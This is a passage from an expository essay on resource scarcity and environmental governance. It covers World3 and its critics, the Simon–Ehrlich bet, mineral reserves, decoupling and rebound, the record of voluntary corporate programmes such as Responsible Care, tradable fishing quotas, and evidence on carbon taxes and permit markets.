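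The model starts with a fixed stock of resources, enough for about 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Population and industry tend to grow exponentially. As the stock shrinks, industry has to spend more and more of its capital on obtaining resources, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories. In the standard run, output and then population fall during the twenty-first century.

When the team doubled the stock of resources, industry grew for longer and the resulting pollution caused the collapse instead. Even when they combined "unlimited" resources with pollution control, higher farm yields and effective birth control, the collapse was not delayed beyond 2100, according to a report reprinted in Creative Computing (1976).

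This result depends on how the model represents technology. Most of the improvements were single steps, such as a cut in pollution per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level. The modellers were right that a one-off gain cannot support endless growth in material use, and recycling a fixed share of waste has the same weakness in Gazeau's equations. But their assumption that gains would stop largely determined the result.

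Robert Solow, an economist at the same university, objected that the model gave people no way to see a shortage coming and gradually change what they used. He told the reporter that if manufacturers still made cars as they had 30 years earlier, "we would have run out of steel before now". But he thought people polluted too much because a flaw in the price system lets them use air and water for nothing, and he favoured charging them.

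In a 1973 article whose title included the phrase "Measurement without Data", William Nordhaus of Yale criticised *World Dynamics*, a 1971 book by Jay Forrester, whose methods the Meadows team had adopted. In an interview that appears in Spanish in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he credited the MIT researchers with making explicit and quantitative what had been only a public impression. But he compared their method to announcing that a computer had predicted that cancer would disappear within fifty years, and then admitting that nobody had done any research on cancer.

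By 1992 Nordhaus had a more qualified view. He thought invention and markets could keep shortages of resources that people own from seriously slowing growth, but that economists could not promise that markets alone would solve environmental problems.

Spodek, defending *The Limits to Growth* in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth*, complains that almost all the book's critics call its simulations predictions. The team did present them as scenarios, each depending on its assumptions. That answers anyone who mocks the book because the world has not yet collapsed, but it doesn't answer Solow, who objected to the assumptions.

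Researchers have since compared World3 with real data. In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Herrington tested four scenarios and found that two fit the data best. One assumes a larger stock of resources and ends in collapse through pollution. The other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. In both, growth halts at about the present time. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) adjusted the model's settings to fit the historical record more closely. Their version still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, with slightly higher and later peaks than the original.

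These studies are weaker evidence than they seem. All the main scenarios rise together for most of the twentieth century and separate only around now, so a good fit to the past does little to show which one the world is following. Data from a period of growth also can't establish how steeply output would fall after the peak.

In *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, the blogger eoinaldo repeats another objection, popularised by the writer Kevin Kelly: if World3 starts in 1600 or 1800, it produces a collapse about a century later. The 1800 result suggests that World3 has no good way to represent what people invented over the following century. The 1600 result is weaker evidence, because a model of industrial society may not apply to that period.

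### The bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon invited anyone who expected scarcity to bet on it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb* (1968), accepted. He and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

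All five metals in the Simon–Ehrlich bet were cheaper after inflation, although world population had grown by about 850 million. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 (both figures are from Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet*). Simon saw the result as support for his argument in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that human minds matter more than any mineral.

The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper's price to a new way of extracting the metal from a kind of ore that companies could not previously use, which fits Simon's thesis well. Tin's price fell mainly because an international cartel that had been holding it up ran out of money in 1985, a cause unrelated to invention or the amount of tin in the ground.

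Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested Ehrlich's bet on the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, 99 in all. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. The decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for his side, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

The 61.6 per cent figure is less firm than it sounds because most of the periods overlap. The calculation counts the boom at the end of the series repeatedly, and 109 years contain only ten separate decades. An earlier analysis that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of those decades by large margins, and also a single bet on the whole century. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) found that, of the five metals, only copper and chromium were more expensive in 2024 than in 1980, though its tungsten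 figures stop in 2019. According to Econlib, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie concluded that their prices in 2022 were not much different from those in 1900.

Prices for most of these metals have swung widely around a fairly flat trend, while population and metal use have grown enormously. Because of these swings, prices over any one decade are weak evidence for either side. Over the long run, though, Simon was closer to the truth about metals than Ehrlich, who had expected growing demand to make them steadily scarcer.

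In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on a list of trends that included global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused, saying he would bet instead on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Each side would probably have won a bet on the measures it preferred.

### Reserves and prices today

Prices alone are a poor measure of scarcity. Donella Meadows argued that they are almost unrelated to physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone, because governments, cartels and speculators move them. A better measure would also include how much of each mineral companies know they can mine.

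*Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, by Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues, examined 48 minerals from 1957 to 2015 for three signs of exhaustion: rising prices, falling production and a shrinking ratio of reserves to yearly production. Production of most minerals had grown. Only thallium showed a clear upward trend in price, and only iron ore and soda ash had a clearly falling ratio of reserves to production.

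The typical ratio stayed at around 50 years throughout, though people often misread it as the time left before supplies run out. Companies have little reason to pay to find ore they will not mine for a century, so they stop looking once they have a few decades' supply. In the 1920s, according to *Hotelling's Theorem*, the chief geologist of the US Geological Survey predicted that American oil reserves would be gone by 1934. He had treated the oil that companies had found so far as all there was.

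Finding no clear trend does not prove that there is none, especially when prices are this erratic. But the same methods detected the growth in production, so they would probably have detected a strong trend towards exhaustion too.

In October 2025 the World Bank's *Inflationary Pressures Ease, But Geopolitical Tensions Cloud Outlook* (2025) forecast that commodity prices would fall by 7 per cent in 2026, to their lowest level in six years. They are now on course to rise by 23 per cent, according to the Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026). Aluminium, copper and tin have all reached record highs, and energy prices are up 32 per cent.

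War in the Middle East cut the supply of oil, while electric vehicles, renewable energy and data centres raised demand for metals. These events show the price mechanism working under stress, not that the Earth is running out of anything. The World Bank expects oil consumption to fall by 2.5 per cent, partly because people are switching to electric power.

Food prices are rising by about 10 per cent, and the World Bank fears that a worse outcome could push more people into extreme poverty. Markets match demand to supply for both copper and grain. Builders can use plastic when copper is too expensive, but poor families eat less when they can't afford grain.

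### Deutsch's critique

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the spaceship comparison more completely than Simon did. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he denies that the Earth was ever a life-support system that supplied what people needed. He points out that he would die of exposure on a winter's night in Oxfordshire without clothes, shelter or fire. Even in the African valleys where humans evolved, people faced parasites, predators, unsafe water and frequent hunger. People stay alive in both places because they know how to build houses, grow food and purify water.

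On this view, a material becomes a resource only when somebody knows how to use it. Uranium was of little use before physicists understood fission. Deutsch recalls an acquaintance in the 1970s who thought colour television could not last because its screens needed europium, a rare element, to produce red light. Manufacturers later abandoned that kind of screen. The move away from europium was gradual, since some early flat screens still used it in their lamps, but the acquaintance had wrongly assumed that people would always make televisions in the same way.

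Deutsch draws two maxims from such cases: "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". Since nobody can foresee every problem, he argues, a society's best protection is its ability to create new knowledge quickly. Rules that hold technology at its present level would leave people defenceless against unforeseen problems, such as a new disease or an asteroid.

The argument works well against Ward's and Fuller's spaceship imagery, and against anyone who treats present reserves as the total supply. It works less well against Boulding, who also thought knowledge more important than matter or energy. It also doesn't show that people can do without common rules. If people built their life-support system themselves, they also have to maintain it, and a city's clean water system needs more upkeep than an unpolluted river.

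Deutsch also insists that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, so nobody can promise that a particular invention will arrive in time. At current emissions the world will use up its carbon budget for 2°C in about 24 years, and a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air may take 10 years or 60 to develop. He wanted people to put more effort into cooling the planet and living well at higher temperatures. Solar geoengineering is the obvious candidate for cooling it, but governments would have to agree on a target temperature.

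### What prices leave out

Prices encourage people to conserve copper because somebody owns it. A mine owner has a financial reason to leave ore in the ground because it can be sold later, but a government that limits emissions cannot sell the room it leaves in the atmosphere. Pretis and colleagues concluded from their study of minerals that policymakers should worry less about mineral exhaustion and more about the climate, forests and fisheries, which lack prices that reflect their scarcity.

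Resources cites an estimate that global companies cause almost $3 trillion a year in pollution, damage to ecosystems and harm to health, enough to wipe out their profits if they had to pay for it. In practice their profits would not disappear, because companies would raise prices and change their methods. Without a price on the damage, they lack that incentive to change.

Finding ways around scarcity can make the problem of waste worse. When oil became expensive, companies found more of it and developed ways to extract it from shale, and burning the extra oil adds carbon dioxide to the air. Mining poorer ores also creates more waste. A mine whose ore contains 1 per cent copper has to dig and crush at least 100 tonnes of it to produce one tonne of metal, and at half that concentration it has to process at least 200. The price of the copper covers this work but not necessarily any river pollution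 it causes.

The lack of a price on pollution also affects what people invent. Inventors earn money by saving customers something they pay for, and most polluters pay nothing to use the atmosphere, so there is little reward for inventing ways to pollute less. DuPont, for example, searched harder for CFC substitutes when regulation seemed likely and less when it did not. *Resources* adds that rivals can copy a new technique cheaply, so companies invest too little in research even where customers would pay for the result.

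Deutsch's warning about rules that freeze invention therefore applies only to some rules. A ban on a field of research may stop people from learning how to protect themselves, but a limit on a pollutant leaves them free to find any method that meets it. The limit on CFCs led to inventions that the market had not produced. Boulding's taxes would work in the same way.

Inventors have also created many of the hazards. Around 1930, CFCs replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes poisoned people in their homes. CFCs were safe to breathe, but they damaged the ozone layer, and the HFCs that replaced them warm the climate. Deutsch would reply, correctly, that each problem led to a better solution. But governments needed a treaty to reach those solutions, and the damage built up slowly enough for scientists to discover it.

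A single disastrous act may not leave enough time for invention to respond. Deutsch thinks open societies can stay ahead of their enemies by learning faster. In 2020, scientists produced Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, far faster than ever before, but the virus had spread around the world within about three months. Faster invention helps, and could eventually help a great deal, but an attacker has to succeed only once and can choose when to begin. No price rises as somebody gets closer to releasing a pathogen, so people get no signal like the one that led Hayek's tin users to economize.

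### Decoupling and rebound

Optimists hope that economic growth can continue while its damage shrinks, which economists call decoupling. In relative decoupling, resource use or pollution still grows, but more slowly than the economy. In absolute decoupling, it falls while the economy grows. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and material use per unit of output falls by 1 per cent a year, total use still rises by about 2 per cent a year and doubles in about 35 years. Because the planet can absorb only a limited amount of waste, relative decoupling like this only delays the damage.

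The world as a whole has managed relative decoupling. Since 1990 economic output has more than doubled, while fossil carbon dioxide emissions have risen by about two thirds. The UN's International Resource Panel estimates that material extraction has more than tripled since 1970, but the economy has grown more over the same period.

Some countries have achieved absolute decoupling. Britain has roughly halved its carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80 per cent. Some of that fall came from importing goods that it used to make, but emissions including those imports have also fallen, though by less. Our World in Data observed in 2025 that many countries had made progress while global fossil emissions continued to rise. The Global Carbon Project expects global fossil emissions to fall in 2026, a year of war and scarce oil, but they also fell in 2009 and 2020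 and soon recovered.

Efficiency gains often save less than engineers expect, because people respond to a lower cost by using more. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year and burns 1,000 litres of fuel. A car that is twice as efficient should save 500 litres. But fuel for each journey now costs half as much, so the driver covers 12,000 kilometres and burns 600 litres, saving only 400. The other 100 litres, a fifth of the expected saving, is the rebound. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described an extreme case in 1865, when he argued that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

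Most estimates for household energy put the direct rebound at between a tenth and a third of the expected saving. The rebound across a whole economy is probably larger, because people spend the money they save on other things that need energy. Paul Brockway, Steve Sorrell and colleagues concluded in 2021 that it might cancel more than half of the saving, though the evidence comes largely from models and is uncertain. A fuel tax would reduce the rebound by keeping driving from becoming so cheap.

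For carbon dioxide, even absolute decoupling can be too slow, because the gas accumulates. Suppose the world economy grows by 3 per cent a year and total emissions start from the present 43.3 billion tonnes. The table shows the results of different rates of improvement, each continued indefinitely.

| Yearly cut in emissions per unit of output | Change in total emissions | Kind of decoupling | All future emissions |
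|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Up 2% a year | Relative | No limit |
| 2.9% | None | On the border | No limit |
| 4% | Down 1.1% a year | Absolute | About 3,800 billion tonnes |
| 6.7% | Down 3.9% a year | Absolute | About 1,055 billion tonnes, the budget for 2°C |

The economy in the third row would do exceptionally well by historical standards, but it would still emit more than three times the budget. Britain's emissions have fallen by about 2 per cent a year since 1990, roughly half the rate the whole world would need.

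## Company action on shared damage, with and without a binding limit

Companies sometimes pay to cut pollution that the law doesn't require them to cut. If enough of them did this, step 3 of the spaceship argument would fail, because people could protect the atmosphere and the oceans without common rules. Voluntary promises have a poor record, however. Companies have done better where they own tradable shares of a resource or pay for each tonne of pollution, but in both cases a public authority first sets the total allowed or the price of the damage.

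### The case for voluntary action

The Swiss industrialist Stephan Schmidheiny and nearly fifty other company heads formed the Business Council for Sustainable Development before the 1992 Rio summit. Their book *Changing Course* (1992) promoted "eco-efficiency", producing more value with fewer materials and less pollution. They expected companies in competitive markets to take the lead, but they also wanted prices to reflect environmental damage, which companies cannot arrange by themselves. A steelmaker that added the cost of its carbon dioxide to its prices would lose customers to a rival that did not.

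Michael Vandenbergh and Jonathan Gilligan have made the fullest case for private governance, in which companies, campaign groups and other private bodies make rules that people usually expect from governments. In *Beyond Politics* (2017), they observe that many people resist climate policy because they dislike a larger role for government. Such people may object to a carbon tax but not to a retailer's programme for its suppliers. Private programmes can also start while legislators are deadlocked.

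A retailer can also influence production abroad. American regulators have no authority over a toy factory in southern China, but a chain that buys half its toys can make lower energy use a condition of the next order. The main example in *Beyond Gridlock* (Vandenbergh and Gilligan, 2019) is Walmart, which worked with the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, to cut 20 million tonnes of greenhouse gases from its supply chain. When Vandenbergh and Gilligan asked dozens of audiences to guess who had announced a goal of that size, people always assumed it was a government (*Why private 'actors' are taking center stage on climate change*).

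Twenty million tonnes is a lot for one company, but the world emits that much carbon dioxide in about four hours. Vandenbergh and Gilligan thought that private action as a whole could cut a billion tons a year over a decade, or a little over 2 per cent of today's yearly total. They presented this as a way to buy time while governments move slowly. In *Going Private*, a review of their book, Farber (2018) reports that they think relying on any single strategy is a mistake. Their claim is much more modest and much easier to defend than the claim that business can replace common rules.

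### Responsible Care

The chemical industry gave researchers an unusually good test of voluntary action. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so one firm's accidents hurt the reputation of the others, however careful they were. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, points out that associations have imposed them only in industries that citizens and governments distrust or consider unsafe.

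The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of pollution for companies to reach. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and a company could in principle have met it by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check the assessment. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

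Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the reports of toxic releases that US law requires factories to file. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because some are far more dangerous than others. They also accounted for large plants emitting more than small ones by estimating how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scoring each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. They then averaged the scores for each company and compared members with non-members.

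Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, which makes sense if they had the most reputation to lose. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to belong. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

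Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Members of Responsible Care made steady progress, but after 1990 reductions sped up only among non-members. Someone who looked only at members might therefore have credited the programme for their progress. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards companies that had not joined.

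The comparison has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier, and the models explained little of the variation between companies. The data also left out accidents and worker safety, which the codes covered. Still, the result fits the programme's design. A dirty company could join, gain the protection of the programme's name and change very little, because outsiders could not easily tell it from a clean one.

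King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which one study judged highly successful. The institute could pass its findings to the federal nuclear regulator and had done so twice, and in one case the regulator shut a plant down. A chemical association would have found it hard to be as strict, because competition law limits the penalties rival companies can impose on each other.

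By 2002 the chemical industry had tightened its programme, replacing the codes with a new management system and adding compulsory security rules with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This was a reasonable response to the criticism and brought the programme closer to regulation.

### Climate promises

A corporate climate target is a voluntary promise that no outside body can enforce. The economists Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu (2025) followed up on 1,041 companies that had promised to cut emissions by 2020. About 60 per cent met their targets, 9 per cent missed them, and 31 per cent stopped mentioning them before the deadline. The press reported on only three of the 88 failures, and the researchers found no sign that investors punished the companies that failed. Yet announcing the targets had brought companies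 better press and higher environmental ratings.

A success rate of 60 per cent is better than a cynic would expect, but the companies chose their own targets, and lockdowns cut many firms' emissions in the final year. The targets that disappeared matter more for the argument, because a company that can drop a promise unnoticed has little reason to keep it once it becomes expensive.

Walmart's record shows that private governance can reach far beyond one company but still depends on governments. In 2024 Walmart announced that its suppliers had reported projects totaling more than a billion tonnes of emissions cuts, six years ahead of schedule. Later that year it said it would probably miss its own 2025 and 2030 targets, partly because of energy policy and infrastructure in the countries where it operates, which help determine how its stores' electricity is generated.

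Banks tried to act together through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 under the UN Environment Programme. Its members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

Banks had a reason to act as a group. If one bank refuses to finance a coal mine, the mining company can usually borrow from another, so the first bank loses the interest and the mine opens anyway. If most large banks refuse, borrowing becomes harder and more expensive, and some mines will not be built. The banks in the alliance were therefore tempted to free ride, like the countries in Barrett's treaties.

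Members began to leave the alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election on a promise of more oil and gas production. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership broke competition law. The remaining banks relaxed their temperature goal in April 2025, and on 3 October, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, the alliance closed immediately after a vote of its members. Its advice on setting targets is still available to any bank. Asset managers had suspended a similar group earlier in the year, shortly after BlackRock, the largest of them, left (ESG Dive (2025)).

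The closure does not prove that the banks' lending changed, because a bank can keep its own target without belonging to a group. But it shows a problem that also affected the chemical companies. A voluntary group without penalties attracts members who want the reputation of membership without doing the work, while a group of competitors that punishes its members risks being treated as a cartel. Governments can impose the same rule on every bank without that risk.

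### When companies act alone, and when they stop

Saving money by cutting waste is the most dependable motive for voluntary action. If a company can avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide by spending $10 on insulation that saves $15 of fuel, it gains $5 by doing so. If the next tonne costs $40 to avoid and also saves $15, the company will stop unless avoiding that tonne brings it other benefits worth at least $25.

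Reputation may supply part of the $25. *Beyond Politics* (Phillips, Gilligan and colleagues, 2018) records a panel at which Vandenbergh, Gilligan and speakers from Intel and the investment firm Carlyle discussed what companies gain from climate action, mainly energy savings and a better public image. One hundred companies had recently reaffirmed their climate commitments after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Reputation is worth most to companies that customers recognise. A supermarket chain may lose shoppers if it ignores the climate, but a cement maker faces less of this pressure because few people know who made the cement in their house.

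Companies also act voluntarily because they fear regulation, but this motive weakens when regulation seems less likely. DuPont, for example, cut back its search for CFC substitutes when rules seemed unlikely. The chemical association had long tried to protect its members from government intervention, and a voluntary programme can help do that whether or not it reduces pollution. Voluntary action may therefore delay binding rules as well as help in the meantime. Legislators who want companies to act voluntarily do best to maintain a credible threat of legislation.

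Companies also want to avoid lawsuits. King and Lenox note that a chemical firm could cite its membership of Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, so the programme worked like insurance. Real liability gives a stronger incentive to be careful, but only up to the value of the company. For example, a firm worth $1 billion might do work that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. It has a financial reason to spend at most that much on prevention, a thousandth of what would be worthwhile for everyone else.

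This gap is small for a factory that might pollute a stream and enormous for a laboratory that might release a pathogen. It may also be large for companies that develop advanced AI. Compulsory insurance would narrow it, although no insurer could pay for a catastrophe on that scale either. Lawsuits work badly for carbon dioxide because, as Boulding argued, few victims lose enough to sue.

### Ownership of fish

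Supporters of "free-market environmentalism" blame most environmental damage on a lack of ownership. The idea is best known from a 1991 book of that name by the American economists Terry Anderson and Donald Leal. Supporters prefer giving people rights they can defend and sell to having officials tell them what to do. Tradable fishing quotas are the most widely tested example of such rights.

Governments had often tried to protect fish by fixing a total catch for the season and closing the fishery when the boats reached it, so crews raced to catch fish before the closure. The Environmental Law Institute's *Catch Shares* (2026), a favourable review of a book on the subject, describes how red snapper crews in the Gulf of Mexico went out in bad weather, burned extra fuel and then landed their fish at the same time, when prices were lowest. Limits on each trip made things worse, because crews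 threw back smaller fish to make room for more valuable ones.

Under a quota system, each boat owns a percentage of the total catch and can sell or lease that share. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten fishermen with equal shares of a 10,000-pound limit, who may each catch 1,000 pounds. If the limit falls to 5,000 pounds the next year, each may catch 500.

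The shares change what a fisherman gains from restraint. Suppose leaving 1,000 pounds in the water this year would allow the fleet to catch an extra 1,500 pounds later. When boats race for the catch, a skipper who leaves 100 pounds behind loses them to another boat. With a 10 per cent share, he gives up 100 pounds when officials lower the limit by 1,000 and gets 150 later. He therefore has a reason to support the lower limit and to report neighbours who cheat. A quota owner bears the same fraction of the loss as of the gain, unlike Hardin's herdsman.

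The best-known study, *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello et al., 2008), compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had adopted tradable quotas. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below a tenth of its highest recorded level. By 2003 about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this measure, but the rate among those with quotas was about half that of the others. Before the quotas were adopted, the two groups had been declining in similar ways. Costello et al. calculated that only 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003 if every fishery had adopted quotas in 1970.

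That calculation assumes that quotas caused the difference. But governments may be more likely to introduce quotas where fish are already doing well, since there is more profit to share, or they may introduce them in an emergency. Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, found that the two groups had not followed parallel trends before the quotas. To correct for this, they used a country's adoption of quotas for other things, such as forests, hunting and pollution, because a government that likes quotas in general will tend to use them for fish too, whatever condition the fish are in.

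Isaksen and Richter still found that quotas lowered the probability of collapse by about 7 to 8 per cent on average, but the benefit took about a decade to appear. Quotas worked better when owners could sell them. They also worked better for fast-growing and valuable species and in countries that protect ownership well. Many fisheries had either suitable fish or suitable institutions, but few had both.

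### The limit and the shares

A quota is a share of a total that somebody has to set. Isaksen and Richter acknowledge that how the fish fare depends mainly on the size of that total and what it covers. They also point out that Costello's team could not separate the effect of tradable shares from that of having a limit, though later work by some of that team suggests that the shares have some additional effect.

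American fisheries law provides evidence about the effect of a binding limit alone. Since 1996 it has required officials to reduce the catch when a fish population falls below a scientific threshold, and to plan for its recovery, normally within ten years. The European Union had no comparable requirement until 2013. In *Regulating Biological Resources*, Frank and Oremus (2025) found that depleted American populations under recovery plans grew by 52 per cent relative to depleted European populations. Catches and revenue returned at least to their earlier levels. For at least 69 per cent of the populations that recovered, the plan increased the fishery's long-run value. The weakest results came from places such as New England, where crews often exceeded the limits.

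Few of these American fisheries relied on individual quotas. In *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries*, Melnychuk, Kurota and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion from the histories of 288 fisheries worldwide. Recovery plans helped depleted populations more than any other measure, while individual quotas had no clear effect when considered separately. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, a study of bottom-dwelling fish off western North America, found that several ways of dividing the catch can work as long as the catch limit follows scientific advice and officials enforce it.

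The shares do have other advantages. Snapper crews in the Gulf have stayed within the total catch limit every year since quotas began in 2007, and they make shorter trips and get better prices. Spiegel and colleagues, who are critical of quotas, cite a finding that American programmes cut discards of unwanted species by an average of 31 per cent within five years, but add that the amount of fish in the sea has changed little.

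Critics of catch shares object mainly to who benefits. Officials usually hand out the first shares according to past catches, so those who fished hardest receive the most. Some owners then buy up the rest or lease their shares to others, and small boats disappear. The public limit makes the shares valuable and the first owners collect the gain, a pattern Henry George would have recognised. American law states that quotas are privileges and not property, so the government can withdraw them. That weakens the owners' reason to think long-term, but it leaves officials free to respond if the fish decline.

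National governments could hardly have introduced these systems without an international rule. Before the 1970s, foreign fleets could fish close to most coasts, and coastal states could not limit their catch. Negotiators at the UN conference on the law of the sea then agreed that each coastal state could control fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Beyond that limit, on the high seas, countries have to agree on the total catch.

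### Pollution taxes and permit markets

Governments can charge for polluting the atmosphere, even though nobody can own a share of it as a fisherman owns a share of the catch. They can tax each tonne emitted, as Boulding and Hardin both recommended, or issue a fixed number of permits and let companies trade them.

Suppose two companies each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant. Company A can clean up for $20 a tonne because its equipment is old and easy to improve. Company B has already made the easy changes and would have to spend $60 a tonne. The government wants to reduce total emissions from 200 tonnes to 120.

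It could order each company to cut 40 tonnes, or it could give each company 60 tradable permits, each good for one tonne. A will sell a permit for anything over $20, and B will buy one for anything under $60. Suppose they settle on $40.

| | Company A | Company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost if each must cut 40 tonnes | $800 | $2,400 | $3,200 |
| Tonnes cut with trading | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Cost of cleaning up with trading | $1,600 | $0 | $1,600 |
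| Payment for 40 permits | Receives $1,600 | Pays $1,600 | $0 |
| Final cost with trading | $0 | $1,600 | $1,600 |

Emissions are 120 tonnes with or without trading, but trading halves the cost and leaves each company $800 better off. The government does not need to know either company's clean-up costs, because the permit price leads the company with the cheaper method to do the clean-up, much as the price of tin in Hayek's example leads the users who can most easily do without tin to give it up. The permit price also gives B a continuing reason to look for a method that costs less than $40.

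Trading permits makes the reduction cheaper, but the limit is the only reason it happens. If the government had issued 200 permits, both companies would have had all they needed, the price would have been zero, and neither would have cleaned up anything.

A tax can produce a similar result. At $40 a tonne, A would clean up all 100 of its tonnes and B would pay the tax, leaving total emissions at 100. At $15, neither company would cut its emissions. A tax therefore gives companies a predictable price but leaves total emissions uncertain, and permits do the reverse. Either way, somebody has to make a public decision about the tax rate or the number of permits.

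Trading can also leave some places as polluted as before. Company B still emits 100 tonnes. The location of those emissions doesn't matter if the pollutant is carbon dioxide, but if it is poisonous smoke, B's neighbours get no relief while A's get clean air. Permit markets therefore suit planetary problems better than local ones.

### What carbon prices have achieved

Governments now have 87 carbon taxes and permit markets, which cover just over 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The schemes raised more than $107 billion in 2025.

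Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, combined 80 studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes. Each study compared actual emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the price. On average, the schemes cut emissions by 10.4 per cent in their early years. Because striking results are more likely to be published than weak ones, the team made a second estimate using only studies large enough to detect a modest effect. This reduced the average to 6.8 per cent, with a range from 4 to 15 per cent across the schemes.

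The team judged that nearly half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, but excluding them hardly changed the average. It could not explain why some schemes worked better than others. Pilot markets in China cut emissions by about 13 per cent at low prices, and British Columbia's tax cut them by about 5 per cent at a higher price. Too few researchers have studied what happens when an existing price rises, so these figures can't be used to reliably estimate the effect of a price of $100 or $200.

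Newer research on the European Union's carbon dioxide market, the oldest large one, has similar findings. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2025) used official records of French manufacturers and found that the market had led regulated firms to cut emissions by 14 to 16 per cent. They detected no loss of output and no sign that firms had moved polluting production elsewhere. The firms had emitted less for each unit they produced (Microeconomic Insights' *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*).

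Electricity companies responded more slowly. According to IÉSEG's *Has the European carbon market really reduced emissions from the electricity sector?*, the market had no net effect on their emissions at first but later led to significant cuts. Governments had issued too many permits for the first three years, and by 2007 their price had fallen almost to zero.

Bogachev and Venmans (2026) compared the sectors in the European market with the same sectors in the United States, Japan, New Zealand and Australia, and found that European emissions had fallen faster. They put more weight on comparing European plants inside and outside the market, because other events, including cheap shale gas in America and nuclear plant closures in Japan, complicate the comparison between countries.

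The evidence that carbon prices work is much stronger than the evidence for voluntary programmes. But staying within the 2°C budget would take cuts of about 3.9 per cent every year, and the single reduction of 6.8 per cent from carbon prices equals less than two years of those cuts.

Carbon prices have been too low, and have covered too few emissions, to have a larger effect. The World Bank puts the average price at nearly $21 a tonne, while the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. More than two thirds of the world's emissions have no direct price. The studies therefore test weak versions of the policy, and economists who favour carbon prices can fairly say that governments have hardly tried it.

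### Who decides the total

Fishing quotas and pollution permits combine markets and governance, which the debate often treats as alternatives. A public body decides how many fish may be caught or how much smoke may be released, and the owners of the quotas and permits decide among themselves who catches the fish or cuts the smoke. Without the public limit, they would have nothing to trade. Companies need no common limit to save fuel or to use less copper when it becomes expensive. They do need one for damage that falls mostly on other people, where a market can find the cheapest way to meet a limit but gives nobody a reason to set it.

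Setting a binding limit is a political decision that governments can reverse. Australia repealed its carbon tax in 2014, two years after introducing it. Canada dropped its charge on fuels in April 2025, which largely explains why the world's revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20 per cent that year (H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*). In July 2026 the European Commission proposed to lower the EU's limit more slowly after 2030, partly to help industry compete. DevelopmentAid notes that authorities would then still be issuing new permits in the 2040s. Under the present rules they would stop around the end of the 2030s. Companies that lose a little money on each tonne they emit will lobby over the number of permits, just as fishing crews do over the total catch.

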